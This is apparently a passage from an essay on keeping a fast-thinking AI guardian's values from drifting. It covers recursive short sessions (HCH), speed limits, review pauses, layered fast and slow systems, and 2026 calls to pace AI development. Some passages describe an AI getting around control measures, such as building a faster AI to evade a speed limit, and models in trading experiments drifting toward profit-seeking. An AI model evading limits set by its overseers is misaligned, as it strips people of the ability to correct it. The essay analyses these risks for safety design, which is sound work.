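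A guardian could work through many short sessions instead of being one mind that lives for centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a way to get the results of long deliberation from such sessions. A person receives a question and a limited time to answer it. They can pass smaller questions to copies of themselves, who have the same time limit and can do the same. Christiano called the scheme HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH".

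Suppose each session lasts a subjective hour, each person asks ten questions, and the questions go down six levels. The total is

1 + 10 + 10<sup>2</sup> + … + 10<sup>6</sup> = 1,111,111 hours,

or about 127 years of thinking, although nobody involved has thought for longer than an hour. If all the copies at each level work at the same time, the process takes about seven subjective hours. At k = 1,000, that is 25 seconds.

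Eric Drexler, whose plan for confining superhuman machines Vinge criticised in 1993, later proposed something similar for AI in general. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes advanced AI as a collection of services, each of which does a bounded task with bounded resources and delivers its result. One service might screen samples for new pathogens, another might track missiles, and a third might design better software for the other two. Together they could do much of a guardian's work without any of them needing to spend years thinking about what a person is.

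Like resets, both schemes prevent change from building up in a single mind. Unlike resets, they don't interrupt work, because each session ends when its task is finished. A well-designed guardian would not necessarily object to living so briefly. Bostrom points out that software agents that can copy themselves need not care about the survival of any particular copy. Such an agent cares that something with its goals carries on, and the next session would have the same goals.

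But the sessions still have to share information, and drift can pass through their records. On Monday, one session writes that the archive holds "scans of four million people". On Tuesday, another shortens this to "four million people" to save space. On Wednesday, a third is planning for a flood, reads that four million people live in a building near the river, and sends the repair crews there. The guardian as a whole now treats the copies as people, even though no session has reflected on the moral status of stored copies and a test of each one would find the original values intact.

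Current models show the same weakness when they take over a trading fund from a model that has drifted. Limiting how much the sessions could write to each other wouldn't help much, since Tuesday's change made the note shorter. Makers could keep the original entries and require every session to read those instead of summaries. That would have prevented the mistake about the flood, but the originals would soon be far too long to read in an hour.

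Short sessions can also fail to bound drift, because a tree of sessions that can reproduce 127 years of careful thought can also reproduce its conclusions. For example, one session could compare a patient under anaesthetic with a paused emulation, and another could compare the paused emulation with a stored file. The person at the top would then receive an argument for reinforcing the archive. Sessions that can't put such an argument together may also fail at other long tasks, such as figuring out how an unfamiliar weapon works.

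A tree of sessions has an advantage over a single mind. After a century of reflection, a single mind judges the next argument with whatever values it has by then. In Christiano's scheme, every step goes to somebody who starts with the original values and hasn't grown used to the earlier steps. An argument that moved a little further from those values each time would have to look acceptable to a newcomer at every stage. The makers could also put the same question to a hundred separate trees and compare the answers, which would expose random mistakes but not a flaw in the person they had copied.

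### Speed limits and pauses for review

Makers could also attack the premise that the guardian thinks much faster than people do, by limiting k. If they can tolerate B points of drift and need L years to respond, a steady trend allows a speed of up to

k = B / (r × L).

With B = 10 and L = 0.5, the limit is 2,000 if r is 0.01, 200 if r is 0.1, and 20 if r is 1. So the makers need to know r before they can choose a limit. They could start slowly and raise the speed as they learned more, but at k = 10 it would take a decade to observe a century of thinking.

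Sandberg writes that governments can impose speed limits on computation, and gives the example of delays on stock exchanges to discourage very fast trading. These delays work because they limit how often a trader can act. Delaying the messages a guardian receives would work badly, because the guardian would only have more time to think before it read each one. Its makers would have to limit the computation itself. They would also have to limit the number of copies, since a thousand slow copies could still change each other's minds.

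The guardian might find a way around the limit. Omohundro considered attempts to stop an AI from rewriting its own code and expected a capable system to treat any such barrier as a problem to solve. The system might build another machine to make the forbidden changes, or write a new layer of software on top of the old one. A guardian limited to k = 10 could likewise design a faster AI to do its thinking.

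A speed limit would be much safer if the guardian agreed with it. In another footnote, Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence with no serious rivals could decline to develop technologies that threatened its stability if it wasn't sure it would remain stable. A guardian that understood how thinking might change its values could see its own speed as a similar threat, and so agree to the limit.

Rivals would make it riskier to limit a guardian's speed. Sandberg describes a model in which several teams race to build the first transformative AI and safety work slows them down. The likely result is unsafe AI, and the danger grows if the teams can see each other's progress. A guardian limited to k = 10 could face a hostile AI running at k = 1,000, which would have a hundred hours to plan for every hour the guardian had to respond. A guardian with lasting power might be able to impose the same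 limit on everyone else, but only if it discovered the fast rival in time.

Another method is to let the guardian think at full speed but stop it regularly for review. People would still respond on calendar time, but the premise that the guardian carries on thinking in the meantime would no longer hold, because it would wait for them.

Suppose it stops after every D subjective years, and each review takes L calendar years. It needs D/k calendar years to do the thinking, so a full cycle takes D/k + L. Its average speed is therefore

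D / (D/k + L).

As k increases, D/k shrinks towards zero but L stays the same, so the average speed can never exceed D/L, however fast the guardian thinks between reviews. With a three-month review (L = 0.25) after every ten subjective years, a guardian at k = 1,000 has an average speed of 10 / (0.01 + 0.25), or about 38. At k = 1,000,000, the average is still just under 40.

| Thinking between reviews | Length of review | Average speed at k = 100 | Average speed at k = 1,000 | Upper limit |
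|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 months | 3.8 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 years | 3 months | 29 | 38 | 40 |
| 100 years | 3 months | 80 | 286 | 400 |
| 10 years | 1 week | 84 | 343 | 521 |
| 10 years | 1 year | 9 | 10 | 10 |

Longer stretches of thinking between reviews can raise the average only so far, because they also give the reviewers more to read. At 380 words a minute, ten years of thinking comes to two billion words. About 150 people, each reading eight hours a day without a day off, would need three months to read that. The same people would need two and a half years to review a hundred years of thinking, so the upper limit on the average would still be 40. The makers could raise that limit only by hiring more readers, reading samples or trusting summaries. AI reviewers could read everything, but their own values might drift.

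The pauses would also leave humanity without protection. In the example with an average speed of 38, the guardian works for three and a half days and then stops for three months, so it is off 96 per cent of the time. An attacker who knew the schedule would wait for a review to begin, and even one who didn't would probably strike during a pause. A missile that takes half an hour to arrive would land long before the review was finished.

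### Fast defences and slow reflection

Most threats that need a fast response don't require new thinking about values. Sandberg notes that an airbag's control unit determines whether to fire within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash. Engineers decided years earlier that protecting the driver was worth it, so that question doesn't need to be reconsidered during the crash.

A guardian could have a similar division. One part would intercept missiles and shut down computer viruses at full speed, using a fixed account of whom to protect. Another part could revise that account, but it would think slowly or pause for reviews. Sandberg observes that many human systems already have such layers. Constitutions change slowly, while the laws, policies and fashions built on them change faster. This helps people keep control unless a gap opens between the layers.

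Such a guardian might defend people at k = 1,000, because a country under attack can't wait long for its defences, but reflect on its values at an average speed of 38, or at human speed. Reflecting slowly would usually do little harm. If the guardian takes ten years to decide whether stored copies are people, the archive can stay as it is in the meantime.

Bostrom's distinction between state risks and transition risks, which Sandberg borrows, helps to show when delay is worthwhile. A state risk lasts as long as a situation does, like the chance of nuclear war in a world with nuclear weapons, so it is better to leave the situation quickly. A transition risk comes from making a change, and more time to prepare reduces it. For a guardian, an undefended world is a state risk and a new definition of "person" is a transition risk, so it has reason to build defences quickly but reflect slowly before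 changing such definitions.

A decision about defence can require a judgement about values. When the flood threatens both the town and the archive, the fast part has only minutes to choose which to save. Its makers could tell it to follow the old definition until a review changes it, and to prefer actions that people can later undo. This is sensible, but people may be unable to undo either choice, because both the archive and the town's residents may be impossible to replace.

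The fast part would also wait a long time for guidance. At k = 1,000, a three-month review would last 250 subjective years, and the fast part might make thousands of decisions under a temporary rule during that time. Those decisions could become a habit, as making money did for some language models in the trading experiments. If the slow part then studied the record of what the fast part had done, it could learn the habit too. The makers could clear the fast part's memory after each emergency, but it would then face the next one without that experience.

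It may also be hard to keep reflection out of the fast part. To plan the defence of a hospital, a guardian has to consider which patients it could move and which it would have to leave. Blocking every thought about who mattered more would make the guardian useless, but allowing such thoughts would let it reflect at full speed. The division is easiest to enforce for narrow tasks, such as stopping a missile before anyone knows where it will land. For broader tasks, the makers would have to accept some fast reflection or some slow decisions.

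### What the calls to slow AI would affect

In September 2026, several leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown, but they were talking about the pace of development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that companies must improve the capabilities of AI models more slowly. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, he explained that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

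The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes Amodei's three-step plan. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and governments would then try to reach a wider international agreement. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed with proposed principles for legislation.

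None of these steps limits how fast a finished model thinks. If a company released one new model a year instead of four but ran it at k = 1,000, the model would still do a thousand years' worth of thinking before its successor arrived. A limit on thinking speed, meanwhile, would not stop a company from training more capable models as quickly as its researchers and computers allowed.

The two kinds of limit overlap when AI systems do the research. Faster thinking then brings the next model sooner, so a limit on thinking speed would also slow development. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, reports that Amodei proposed a possible "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their own successors. Such a limit would directly restrict a guardian that trained its own replacements. If it trained one replacement a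 year instead of one a week, forty generations would take forty years instead of nine months, and people would have much longer to notice drift passing from one generation to the next.

Slower development could also help with drift inside a single model. Evaluators working inside a company would already know its systems when something changed, which could shorten the response lag. Researchers could use the extra time to measure r before anyone gave a fast system lasting power. In two calendar years, a system at k = 100 would do two centuries of thinking. That would be enough to reveal a steady trend or a large random walk, but not to rule out rare switches.
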